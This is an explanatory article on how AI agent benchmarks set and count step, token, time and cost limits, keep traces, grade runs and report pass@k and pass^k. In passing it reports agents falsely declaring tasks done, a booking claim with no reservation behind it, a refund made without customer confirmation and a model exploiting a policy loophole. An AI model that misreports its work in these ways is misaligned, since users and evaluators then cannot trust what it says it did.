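# Step limits and complete tool-call traces in the evaluation of AI agents

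## How a tool-using agent is run, stopped and recorded

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, sees their results and decides what to do next. The tools may query a database, run commands on a computer or click on a web page. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed way of judging success. Benchmarks usually set a *limit* on how much an agent may do on each task, measured in steps, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), minutes or dollars, depending on the benchmark. Many also keep an ordered record of what the agent did, called a *trace*.

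Step limits and complete traces are both controls in the laboratory sense. If one agent may take 15 actions on a task and another may take 200, the gap between their scores reflects both their ability and the number of actions they were allowed. A common limit removes the second difference. A trace doesn't hold anything fixed, but it lets an outsider check what a score is based on. In AI safety, "control" often refers to restraining a system that might do harm. A step limit would be a weak restraint, since an agent can delete a database with its first command. The benchmarks described here use limits for measurement.

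### The loop and its parts

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first prompt to the final grade. The prompt contains the task, some instructions and a list of the available tools. The model writes a response, which may include a tool call, a request to execute a named tool with given arguments. Software around the model executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which writes its next response. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe such loops ranging from a handful of calls to thousands of steps.

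An agent consists of a model and its scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and loop code around the model. The environment is whatever the tools act on, such as an airline's database or a virtual desktop. A grader decides whether the run succeeded. The harness is the software that starts the environment, hands out tasks, enforces the limits, keeps the log and calls the grader.

Terminology varies. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls the scaffold an "agent harness" and a run a "trial"; other authors call a run a "trajectory", "rollout" or "episode". The scaffold is also not always clearly separate from the benchmark or the model. Benchmarks often ship with their own scaffold, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, and model providers build tool calling into their interfaces. A score on an agent benchmark always measures,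 in Anthropic's words, "the harness and the model working together".

### One run, counted three ways

An invented example shows how the counting works. It is set in the mock airline from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and tools that let agents read and change its database. Suppose a customer holds a $180 ticket for Friday and can no longer travel that day. She asks for the cheapest direct flight on Saturday, Sunday or Monday, wants to add one checked bag, agrees to pay by the card on file, and asks for the total cost of the change.

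| Turn | What the model's response contains | Tool calls | Calls so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the reservation | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Search for direct flights on Saturday, on Sunday and on Monday | 3, in parallel | 4 |
| 3 | Change the flight, add the bag, reopen the reservation to check it | 3, in order | 7 |
| 4 | Tell the customer the cost | 0 | 7 |

The searches in turn 2 do not depend on one another, so the harness can run them at the same time. They return fares of $240, $205 and $260. Turn 3 also contains three calls, but their order matters because the bag goes on the new flight and the check has to come last. The Sunday fare adds $25 and the bag adds $30, so the total in the final message is $55.

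A turn is one model response. This run has four turns and seven tool calls. A step is whatever a benchmark's limit counts, which varies between benchmarks. Yao and colleagues allowed 30 agent actions per task and counted both tool calls and replies to the user. By their rule, the rebooking takes eight steps. In *WebArena*, a benchmark of tasks on replicas of real websites, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) instructed the model to issue one action at a time. Under that instruction, each turn contains one action, so the same work would take eight turns.

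Whether the harness counts turns or tool calls matters when the limit is tight. With a limit of five turns, the agent finishes with one turn left. If the harness counts tool calls instead, it stops the run just after the flight change, so the customer has a seat on Sunday but the bag has not been added.

### How a run ends

Most designers hope that a run will end because the agent submits. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on a virtual desktop computer, the model outputs DONE when it judges the task finished and FAIL when it judges the task impossible. The benchmark includes 30 impossible tasks, for which FAIL is the correct answer. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) uses the same two signals for tasks on Windows. However, a submission is weak evidence of success. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) examined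 runs by small models and found that a sizeable fraction of the failures ended with the model declaring the task done.

A run can also end because the agent has used up its allowed steps, time or money. Some harnesses also stop agents that appear lost. Zhou and colleagues halted a run when the agent repeated an action more than three times on an unchanged page or produced three invalid actions in a row, because they thought such runs were very likely to fail anyway. A run stopped by a limit is a cut-off run, and that run alone doesn't show what the agent would have achieved with more budget.

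A run can also crash because the virtual machine freezes, the model provider's server returns an error, or a bug in the scaffold stops the loop. Evaluators disagree about what to do next. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute, handles crashes separately from limits, and UK AISI's *Running Evals* lists separate tools for errors and recovery. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a run that reaches a limit exits early without an error and goes to the grader, which nearly always marks it incorrect. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) treats the two alike. Its evaluators did not retry runs that ended in an agent error, a timeout or an exceeded budget, and they graded whatever file the agent had left behind. That rule is simple and hard to game, but it penalizes the agent for failures that the infrastructure may have caused.

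### How a run is graded

Graders commonly check the agent's final answer or the final state of the environment. WebArena does both, depending on the task. When the task is to name the customer with the most cancellations, the grader compares the agent's text with a stored answer. Zhou and colleagues used an exact match where answers have a standard form and a check for required phrases where wording may vary. They used a language model as judge where differently written answers, such as "2h58min" and "2 hours 58 minutes", should both pass. When the task is to post a question in a New York forum, a program finds the newest post and checks that it is in the right forum and contains the right words.

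The two methods can disagree about the same run. Anthropic gives the case of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. The reverse happens too. If the harness stops the rebooking run after seven tool calls, the flight and the bag are both correct, but the customer never learns the price. A grader that inspects only the database passes this run, and a grader that reads only the reply fails it. Yao and colleagues closed the gap by multiplying the two results:

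r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the target, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Each is 0 otherwise, so failing either condition makes the reward zero.

State grading accepts any route to the right result, but it can miss errors made along the way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says τ-bench's database check shows whether the agent executed the correct sequence of actions, which is more than its designers, Yao and colleagues, claim. They acknowledge that an agent might issue a refund without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy but still leaves the database in the correct state. The target state can also be too narrow. On a flight-booking task from τ-bench's successor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed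 the evaluation as written, although Anthropic says the customer got a better deal.

### Repeated runs: pass@k and pass^k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Evaluators therefore repeat each task and report one of two summaries. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the probability that all k succeed. For a task that the agent solves 75% of the time, with three independent runs:

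pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%  
pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

Pass@k suits problems where someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, such as coding tasks with tests, while pass^k suits customer service, where every customer expects the right outcome.

Evaluators don't know an agent's true success rate on a task, only that c of n runs succeeded. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for a task as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), or one minus the share of groups in which every run failed. With three successes in four runs and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the pass^2 estimate is 50%. Squaring the observed rate of 75% would give 56%, which is too high on average because the observed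 rate is uncertain.

The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over tasks, and it cannot be calculated from the average success rate alone. In 2024 the best agent on τ-bench's retail tasks, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved about 61% on a single try and had a pass^8 of just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). The much higher actual score implies that the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

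### Where step limits came from

The agent benchmarks of 2023 and 2024 made fixed limits familiar, though their settings are now out of date. Zhou and colleagues allowed 30 state transitions, in effect 30 actions, on each of WebArena's 812 tasks. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps in OSWorld, which they chose heuristically as "enough for most tasks". *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an agent for repairing bugs in software projects, capped spending at $4 per task "due to budget constraints" instead of limiting steps. When the agent reached the cap, the harness submitted the edits made so far. The best agent in each of these three papers solved between 12% and 15% of its tasks.

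Limits on agent runs were first set to control cost. SWE-agent's full test set had 2,294 tasks, so even with a cap of $4 per task, one pass with one model could cost roughly $9,200. Cost is still a concern. Wei and colleagues cite evaluations of computer-use agents in which a single task took 20 to 35 steps and tens of minutes, and could cost more than a dollar.

Limits were also set because agents get stuck. UK AISI recommends them because a model may keep working on a task it has no realistic chance of finishing, and because a single command may hang indefinitely. Wei and colleagues measured the first problem in two small models. Failed runs were about 2.8 times as long as successful ones for EvoCUA-8B and 2.5 times for Qwen3-VL-8B, with far more repeated actions.

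Yang and colleagues had seen the same pattern two years earlier, writing that "agents succeed quickly and fail slowly". Among runs that stayed within the cap, successes took a median of 12 steps and $1.21, while failures took a mean of 21 steps and $2.52. The size of the gap is hard to judge because the figures compare medians with means. Runs that exhausted the budget made up 31% of the total but only 7% of the successes. The team therefore suspected that a larger budget would not raise the score much. That was a reasonable guess about GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind those figures, but runs under one cap cannot show what the stopped agents would have done under a higher one.

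XLANG's *OSWorld* page lists a repaired version in July 2025 and OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, and the group now publishes the traces of the runs it has verified. Evaluations still limit agents' runs, often in several ways at once. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, one scaffold was limited to 120 commands, $5 and 2,400 seconds per request. The other, OpenCode, had no built-in step or cost limit, so only the time limit could cut a run short.

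## What the limit counts

Two benchmarks can both allow 50 steps and still allow very different amounts of work, because a step can be anything from a mouse click to a model response that starts a dozen database searches. Limits in tokens, minutes or dollars avoid this problem but have other shortcomings.

### Turns

A turn limit in UK AISI's Inspect software counts model responses, whatever they contain. A response with twenty pages of reasoning and fifteen tool calls uses one turn, the same as a two-sentence response with no tool calls. The limit therefore favours agents that reason at length and make many tool calls per response.

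Models differ a lot in how many tool calls they make per turn. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in mock versions of a game platform, a music service and a meeting app. On a subset of 265 tasks, GLM-5.2 averaged 52 tool calls in 9 turns, while Grok 4.5 averaged 59 calls in 30 turns. Grok 4.5 had the higher success rate, 65% against 53%, but a limit of 20 turns would probably have stopped many of its runs and few of GLM-5.2's.

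Evaluators commonly limit turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found published limits ranging from 50 to 250 turns. The limits in the benchmark's original paper were 50 turns and $2 of spending.

### Tool calls

A limit on tool calls removes the advantage of sending several calls together. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks for agents that read both text and images, compares limits of 5, 10 and 15 calls. Such a limit still doesn't count reasoning, and it counts a call that reads one record the same as a call that starts an hour of computation.

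The same paper may use the word "step" in two ways. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), a study of agents that reuse notes from earlier tasks, a step is one tool call on most benchmarks, with a limit of 50 on AppWorld and 100 on ScienceWorld. On τ³-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer, the limit of 200 covers turns by the agent, the tools and the customer, so a customer who takes more turns leaves fewer for the agent.

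The gap is larger when agents can write code. Zheng and colleagues built a second version of their benchmark, E-Bench-Code, which adds one tool that runs Python. The code can call the other tools as functions, so an agent that needs details of 40 songs can write a loop and send it as one call instead of making 40.

Across 11 models and 323 tasks, this tool cut the average number of calls per task from 60.4 to 15.9 and the number of turns from 14.9 to 9.9. The average success rate rose from 54.6% to 63.9%, and every model improved. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 68.8% to 81.1%, moving from third place to first, and Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 42.6% to 62.5%, moving from ninth to sixth. The gains were largest on tasks that required filtering by several conditions (10.6 points) and smallest on tasks that depended on an exact threshold (7.6 points), which fits the idea that code mostly helps with mechanical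 work.

Zheng and colleagues point out that fewer calls don't imply less work, because much of the work has moved inside the code. E-Bench and E-Bench-Code have the same tasks and databases, but a limit of 30 calls would cut short the average run on E-Bench and not the average run on E-Bench-Code. To compare the two under one call limit, an evaluator would also have to count the calls made inside the code.

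### Interface actions

On benchmarks with a graphical interface, a step is usually an action such as a click or a keystroke. *LabOSBench* (2026), in which agents operate simulated scientific instruments, allows 50 interaction steps per subtask. OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld, allows 100. Agents average about 30 steps on OSWorld tasks, according to *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the paper on its successor, so a typical run stays well under the 100-step limit.

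Actions also differ in how much they achieve. In the runs XLANG's team analysed for OSWorld 2.0, clicks made up 27% of actions, terminal commands 25%, and waiting 14%. One terminal command can rename a hundred files, which would take hundreds of clicks. An action limit therefore favours agents that use commands and keyboard shortcuts rather than menus. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, file operations and direct calls to software, compared with about 37% for Claude Opus 4.7.

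Some scaffolds count a whole procedure as one step. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes an agent limited to 30 steps on AssistantBench, a benchmark of questions that require web research. In each step, the model plans a few searches, the scaffold runs them and reads the pages, the model writes a finding, and another model call checks it. The paper calls the limit conservative because each step uses far more resources than on its other benchmarks.

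Other evaluators count nearly everything an agent does. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied customer service agents in conversations with manipulative customers, and counted reasoning, replies and tool interactions all as steps. It allowed 50 steps for standard conversations, 100 if the customer spread a request over more messages or began with an unrelated task, and 200 if the customer did both. None of the 4,565 conversations in the main comparison reached the 50-step limit, so it cannot have affected those scores.

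### Agents that send actions in batches

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across email and bank records. Skilled people take a median of about 1.6 hours per task. XLANG's team tested agents with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps, where a step is one round in which the agent sees the screen and responds. Each response contains one tool call in the single-action setting but can contain several in the batched setting. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task in the single-action setting.

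These are the results with the 500-step limit. The partial score is the average share of a task's weighted checkpoints that the agent satisfied.

| Model | Setting | Tool calls per task | Steps per task | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 482 | 103 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Single | 191 | 191 | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 597 | 161 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
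| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 318 | 318 | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 150 | 95 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single | 253 | 253 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | Single | 327 | 327 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | Single | 179 | 179 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | Single | 174 | 174 | 2.8% | 21.5% |

With batching, the two Opus models made about twice as many calls in about half as many steps. The effect on success is less certain. Opus 4.8 completed about two more tasks out of 108 and Opus 4.7 about five more, while Opus 4.7's partial score did not change.

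Only the Opus models appear with both batched and single actions. GPT-5.5 always batches its actions, and the remaining models sent them one at a time. Most comparisons between models therefore also compare different tool settings. The partial scores on Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) show that this matters more under tighter limits. Yutori makes one of the listed agents, Navigator n2, and supplied its results.

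| Model | Setting | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Navigator n2 | Batched | 45.5% | 62.0% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single | 20.0% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 26 points with a limit of 150 steps, but the two are level at 500. GPT-5.5 needs fewer actions per task, 150 compared with 318 for Opus 4.7. It also batches those actions into 95 steps, while the setting used for Opus 4.7 required a separate step for each action. The leaderboard has no 150-step result for Opus 4.7 with batching, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the setting.

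Newer models score higher. Claude Fable 5.1 led the 500-step list in September 2026 with a partial score of 77.9%, but Yutori gives no tool setting for it. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes OSWorld 2.0 results, includes the tool setting, step limit and estimated cost of each run, so readers can compare runs made under similar conditions.

### Messages

A message limit counts every entry in the conversation, including the user's messages, the model's responses and the tool results. In the rebooking example, one request, four responses and seven tool results make 12 messages. If the agent sent its calls one at a time, it would need eight responses and the total would be 16. Batching helps much less under a message limit than under a turn limit, where it halves the count from eight to four.

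A tool result counts as one message whether it contains one line or a whole file. In Inspect, the limit also covers the entire conversation, including any messages from before the agent started. A prompt with many worked examples, each in its own message, would therefore leave the agent fewer messages to use.

### Tokens

Token limits measure computation more closely than step limits do, because they include the model's reasoning. UK AISI lets evaluators count all tokens, only the output (including reasoning), or a weighted mix, such as all output plus a tenth of the input. The choice matters because agents usually read far more than they write. The model receives the conversation so far at each turn, so each turn uses more input tokens than the one before.

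Suppose the first prompt has p tokens and each turn adds a more. Over n turns, the model reads

total input = np + a·n(n − 1)/2

If the prompt has 2,000 tokens and each turn adds 1,000, the model processes a total of about 1.3 million input tokens over 50 turns and 31.6 million over 250, or about 24 times as many for five times the turns.

Scaffolds can slow this growth by shortening the history. In *Pack Light, CarryOn*, Lu, McAuley and Zhang (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0 with the ordinary history and with their system, which replaces old history with records of finished work. Both setups had a limit of 500 steps per task. With the ordinary history, the average input eventually passed 200,000 tokens per turn, and a task used 40.1 million tokens on average. Their system held the input near 65,000 tokens per turn and cut the average per task to 19.3 million, while the partial score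 rose from 43.9% to 49.7%.

A limit on total tokens favours agents that take few turns or keep their history short. On E-Bench, models that sent at least four calls per turn used an average of 0.44 million tokens per task, while Grok 4.5 and Seed 2.1 Pro, which sent about two, used 1.18 million. A limit on output tokens removes most of this difference and favours agents that write little. GPT-5.5 and the batching version of Opus 4.8 took a similar number of steps on OSWorld 2.0, but GPT-5.5 wrote 37,000 tokens per task and Opus 4.8 wrote 224,000.

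Neither kind of token limit covers the time or computing power that tools use. If an agent uses 200 tokens to start a two-hour simulation, only the 200 tokens count toward the limit. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same number of tokens can represent more text for one model than for another.

### Wall-clock time and working time

Time limits, unlike step limits, include the time that tools take to run. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, gives each task its own time limit. According to McFadyen and colleagues, these range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. Time limits favour fast models and agents that do several things at once.

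A time limit also favours agents whose infrastructure happens to be fast. A busy provider may answer slowly or refuse requests for a while, and the delay counts against the agent. The harness can take up time too. XLANG's team adds a three-second pause after each action on OSWorld 2.0, which comes to about 16 minutes over 318 actions. These pauses don't count against the agent there because OSWorld 2.0 limits steps, but they would under a time limit.

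UK AISI's Inspect has a separate limit on working time, which is clock time minus the time a run spends waiting. Waiting includes queuing for a connection to the model, failed requests that Inspect retries, the delay before each retry, and the time a person or another model takes to approve a tool call. If one part of a run is waiting while another is calling the model or running a tool, Inspect generally counts the time as work.

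Inspect can undercount working time because it leaves out background processes that continue while the agent waits. It can also overcount, because some model providers don't report how long a request took, and Inspect then includes time spent on hidden retries. UK AISI therefore advises evaluators to set an ordinary time limit as well. One of its examples combines a working-time limit of 10 minutes with an ordinary limit of 30 minutes.

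### Money

The harness can calculate cost from the token counts and the provider's prices. Zheng and colleagues use the formula

cost = (n_in × p_in + n_cache × p_cache + n_out × p_out) / 10⁶

where n is the number of tokens and p is the price per million. The three terms cover new input, input that the provider has stored from an earlier request, and output. Stored input is cheap. For Opus 4.8 they list $6.25 for new input, $0.50 for stored input and $25 for output, so rereading a long history costs much less than the token count suggests.

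A spending limit favours cheap models. An average E-Bench task cost $3.40 with Opus 4.8 and about $0.05 with Hy3, a model from Tencent. A limit of $2, as in the original SWE-Bench Pro paper, would stop many of the Opus runs but allow a Hy3 run to cost almost 38 times its average. Such a limit is reasonable for deciding which agent a company should buy, but it is a poor way to find out which agent is more capable. Its effect also changes whenever a provider changes its prices.

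### Parallel calls, failures, retries and helpers

Naming the unit does not settle what counts toward the limit in every case. A sensible general rule is to count effort the agent chose to make and exclude failures and overhead that the evaluator's equipment caused. Evaluators should publish whatever rule they use.

A call limit can fall in the middle of a batch of parallel calls. One Hy3 run on E-Bench sent as many as 12 calls in one turn. If the limit allows only some of them, the harness can execute those, reject the whole batch or let it finish. Executing only some may leave the database with an incomplete set of changes. Letting the batch finish and recording the excess seems safest, provided that the harness also caps batch size.

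Failed calls should count toward the limit when the agent caused the failure, because otherwise it could guess at arguments without using up steps. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* goes further on τ³-bench and ends a run after 10 tool errors. McFadyen and colleagues stopped any tool call that lasted more than 180 seconds and returned an error to the model, which could continue in its next turn. When a model call exceeded 90 minutes, they treated it as a technical failure and repeated the whole run.

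Automatic retries shouldn't use up turns, since they are invisible to the agent. Once all retries have finished, Inspect records a single turn. It also records a turn when it reuses a stored response to an identical request, which is consistent because the agent has still taken a turn, even without new computation.

Some agents delegate work to sub-agents, which are further model loops with their own instructions. If the harness counts only the main agent's calls, handing over an entire task counts as one call. Inspect avoids this for turns, tokens and money by adding a sub-agent's use to every active limit. But message limits apply to each conversation separately, so a sub-agent with its own conversation starts its count from zero. A sub-agent used as a tool can also have its own limit. When it reaches that limit, the main agent receives a message and the run continues.

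Bookkeeping includes summarizing old history, saving notes and submitting the answer. Inspect exempts its built-in summarizing calls from the turn limit, but these calls still use computation, so a cost comparison should include them. Lu and colleagues included them and found that managing the history accounted for $3.11 of their system's $23.62 cost per task. Calls by a safety monitor differ from bookkeeping because the agent didn't ask for them. Inspect excludes its monitors and approvers from the turn, token, cost and working-time limits, although the time they take still counts as elapsed time.

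### Converting turns and hours into tokens

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to compare their token limits with those of other evaluators, but published limits come in different units and many evaluators publish none. Of the 61 sources the team reviewed, 69% gave no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no turn limit, though some of those evaluations may not have had a limit to report.

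They converted limits on turns and hours into tokens by using their own runs, which had much larger budgets. For each run, they counted the tokens the agent had used when it reached the published limit. If an agent had used 400,000 tokens by turn 50, that was the run's figure for a 50-turn limit. They averaged these figures for each model and took the median across models.

| Benchmark | Published limit | Approximate equivalent in total tokens |
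|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 50 turns | 473,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 250 turns | 16 million |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 minutes | 932,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.3 hours | 7.3 million |

On SWE-Bench Pro, five times as many turns corresponded to about 34 times as many tokens. This increase is larger than the formula for a growing history predicts, perhaps because agents read longer files and test results later in a run. On Terminal-Bench, about 20 times as many minutes corresponded to only 8 times as many tokens. A cap of 10 million tokens per run may have lowered the token count for the longer runs. That count also applies to few tasks, since half have a limit of 15 minutes or less.

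McFadyen and colleagues appropriately use the conversions only as descriptive reference points. The figures come from six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, all run in one scaffold that summarized the history when it passed 130,000 tokens. A scaffold that summarizes earlier would use fewer tokens for the same number of turns, as happened in the OSWorld 2.0 experiment by Lu and colleagues. A model that sends more calls per turn or reasons longer would also change the figure. Conversions from time also depend on how fast the provider's servers were during the experiment. An evaluator using a different agent would have to measure its token use separately.

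### Combining limits

Because every unit leaves something out, evaluators often combine them. In *Motif 3*, the technical report on a language model, Chung, Lee and colleagues (2026) allowed 250 steps and four hours per task on SWE-bench Verified, with at most 16,000 generated tokens per step. The cap on tokens per step closes the largest gap in a step limit by preventing the agent from reasoning without bound in a single response. When several limits apply, the log should record which one ended the run, because an agent that ran out of time may need a different remedy from one that ran out of steps.

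| Unit | What it misses | Agents it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Length of reasoning, calls per response | Those that batch calls | SWE-Bench Pro, 50 to 250 turns |
| Tool call | Reasoning, calls made inside code | Those that write code | EpiBench, 5, 10 or 15 calls |
| Interface action | Reasoning, how much an action achieves | Those that use commands and shortcuts | OSWorld-Verified, 100 steps |
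| Mixed step | Length of each part | Those that act with little back-and-forth | TACT-Bench, 50, 100 or 200 steps |
| Message | Length of messages, other conversations | Those that delegate | InterCode CTF in UK AISI's sample code, 30 messages |
| Token | Time and computation used by tools | Those with short histories | FrontierMath as run by Epoch AI, 1 million tokens |
| Wall-clock time | Computation per minute | Fast models, parallel work | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 10 minutes to 3.3 hours |
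| Working time | Background work during waits | Those that run background jobs | InterCode CTF in UK AISI's sample code, 10 minutes |
| Money | Speed, computation behind the price | Cheap models | SWE-Bench Pro's original paper, $2 |

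## What the agent is told about its limit and what happens when it runs out

The effect of a 50-turn limit depends on whether the agent is told about it and whether unfinished work can earn credit. An agent that is told it has two turns left can skip an optional test and submit its fix; otherwise, it may still be writing the test when the harness stops it.

### Five choices in the harness loop

A harness designer decides whether to announce the limit, keep showing how much of it remains, warn the agent near the end, and allow a last turn for submitting. The designer also decides how to score a run that ends without a submission. The settings in capitals in this pseudocode for a turn limit represent those choices.

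```
history = [task]
if ANNOUNCE:
    history.add("You have {LIMIT} turns.")

used = 0
submitted = False

while used < LIMIT and not submitted:
    left = LIMIT - used
    if SHOW_BALANCE:
        history.add("{left} turns left.")
    elif left == WARN_AT:
        history.add("Only {left} turns left. Submit soon.")
    response = model(history)
    used = used + 1
    submitted = run_tools(response, history)

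if not submitted and FINAL_TURN:
    history.add("No turns left. Submit what you have.")
    response = model(history, tools=[submit])
    submitted = run_tools(response, history)

if submitted or AT_LIMIT == "grade":
    return grade(environment)
return 0
```

Here `run_tools` executes the tool calls, adds the results to the history and returns True if the agent submitted.

An evaluator can state the step limit once in the prompt, but the agent then has to keep count. Alternatively, the harness can keep count and tell the agent how many steps remain. In *More with Less*, a study of coding agents, Gao and Peng (2026) added a reminder after every tool result: "You have X turns left to complete the task." According to UK AISI, a scaffold in the Inspect software can query how much of a limit remains, so an evaluator can put that figure into the prompt.

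A late warning is a compromise in which the agent works as it would without a limit until it learns that, say, five turns remain. Five turns are plenty for submitting a finished fix but may be too few for writing one, so the best time for the warning depends on the task. Gao and Peng showed agents how much of their limit remained throughout the run, so their results can't be used to predict how well a single late warning would work.

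A final turn after the budget runs out lets an agent submit work it has already finished. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) allows agents to write down answers and close the run in this turn, but blocks any further computation. An agent might still use the turn to keep solving problems. Wang and colleagues checked for this in a version of their benchmark without tools, where some models wrote up their answers in a separate step that did not count against the budget. They examined 300 of these write-ups and found none in which the model had solved a problem anew.

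If the agent still hasn't submitted, the harness can grade whatever state the run has reached or record a zero. Inspect and SWE-agent take the first approach. Gao and Peng's agent saved its patch only when it declared the task done, so a run that reached the limit counted as a failure even if the code was already correct.

### One run, two scores

Suppose a coding agent has six turns to repair a function, and the grader runs hidden tests on the code.

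| Turn | What the agent does | Is the function correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the bug report and opens the file | No |
| 2 | Reproduces the error | No |
| 3 | Edits the function | Yes |
| 4 | Runs the failing test again, which now passes | Yes |
| 5 | Runs the full test suite, which passes | Yes |
| 6 | Starts writing an extra test | Yes |

The harness then stops the run. With a hidden limit and no final turn, the agent scores 1 if the harness grades the state and 0 if it gives a zero to runs without a submission. A final turn would let the agent submit and score 1 under either rule. If the agent had seen a running balance, it would probably have submitted on turn 6 instead of starting another test.

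Grading the state is sometimes the less fair choice. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the shop's policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent stopped while still reading the policy would pass a database check without having decided anything. Scoring the run as zero avoids this false pass but also gives no credit for the finished repair in the coding example. Allowing a final turn handles both cases reasonably well, because the agent has to commit to an outcome.

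### Showing the balance

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested their Budget Tracker on agents that search the web. At the start, it gives the agent brief advice on how to use tools at different budget levels. After each tool result, it lists how many calls to each tool the agent has used and how many remain.

Much of their testing used BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching. Without the tracker, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro made little use of a larger allowance. Raising the limit from 10 to 100 calls per tool increased its average number of searches only from 7.9 to 14.2, and its accuracy from 10.3% to 12.6%. Fewer than 1% of questions needed more than 50 searches. The agent usually stopped by itself, either because it judged an answer sufficient or because it was stuck.

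With the tracker, the same model reached 12.8% with a limit of 10 calls per tool and 14.6% with a limit of 100. It cost 6.8 cents per question at the lower limit, while the agent without the tracker cost 9.9 cents at the higher limit. At a limit of 100, the tracker raised accuracy on BrowseComp by only 1.0 to 2.0 points across the three models tested, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's results varied by about 1.2 points between runs.

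The effect was much larger where the limit stopped many runs. Liu and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

| Tool calls allowed | Solved without tracker | Solved with tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| 60 | 53.2% | not tested |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

With 50 calls allowed, both versions used about 46 calls per task and cost about 19 cents, but the tracker raised the success rate by 18.6 points. That is slightly more than the agent without the tracker gained from ten extra calls. Without the tracker, the agent therefore failed many tasks that it could have solved within 50 calls if it had known about the limit. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of showing the balance from that of the accompanying advice, so either could be responsible for part of the gain.

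A visible limit may also affect runs that never come close to it. On customer service tasks from τ²-bench, an agent without the tracker averaged 6.6 calls per task and had identical results with limits of 30 and 50 calls. With the tracker, its average success rate rose from 61.4% to 63.2% when the limit was raised from 30 to 50, and its pass^4 rose from 28.9% to 36.0%, although it still averaged fewer than seven calls. The agent may have checked more carefully because it saw a higher limit. With only 114 tasks, the difference could also be chance.

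A scaffold can also use the remaining budget to decide whether to pursue a lead, switch to another or stop. One that Liu and colleagues built this way scored 24.6% on BrowseComp with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100 calls per tool, nearly double the ordinary agent's score. Part of that gain came from starting new attempts until the budget ran out. The scaffold scored 18.7% when it stopped at its first verified answer.

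### Predicting whether the budget will last

To use a balance well, an agent has to estimate how much more it will need to finish the task. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability separately from the ability to do the task. They recorded runs without enforcing a limit, then replayed each run turn by turn to the same model. At each turn, they showed the model how much it had used and asked it either to give a range for how much more it would use or to say that the task was impossible within the budget. When scoring these forecasts, they counted runs that exceeded a preset cap, such as 160 turns on SWE-bench, as failures.

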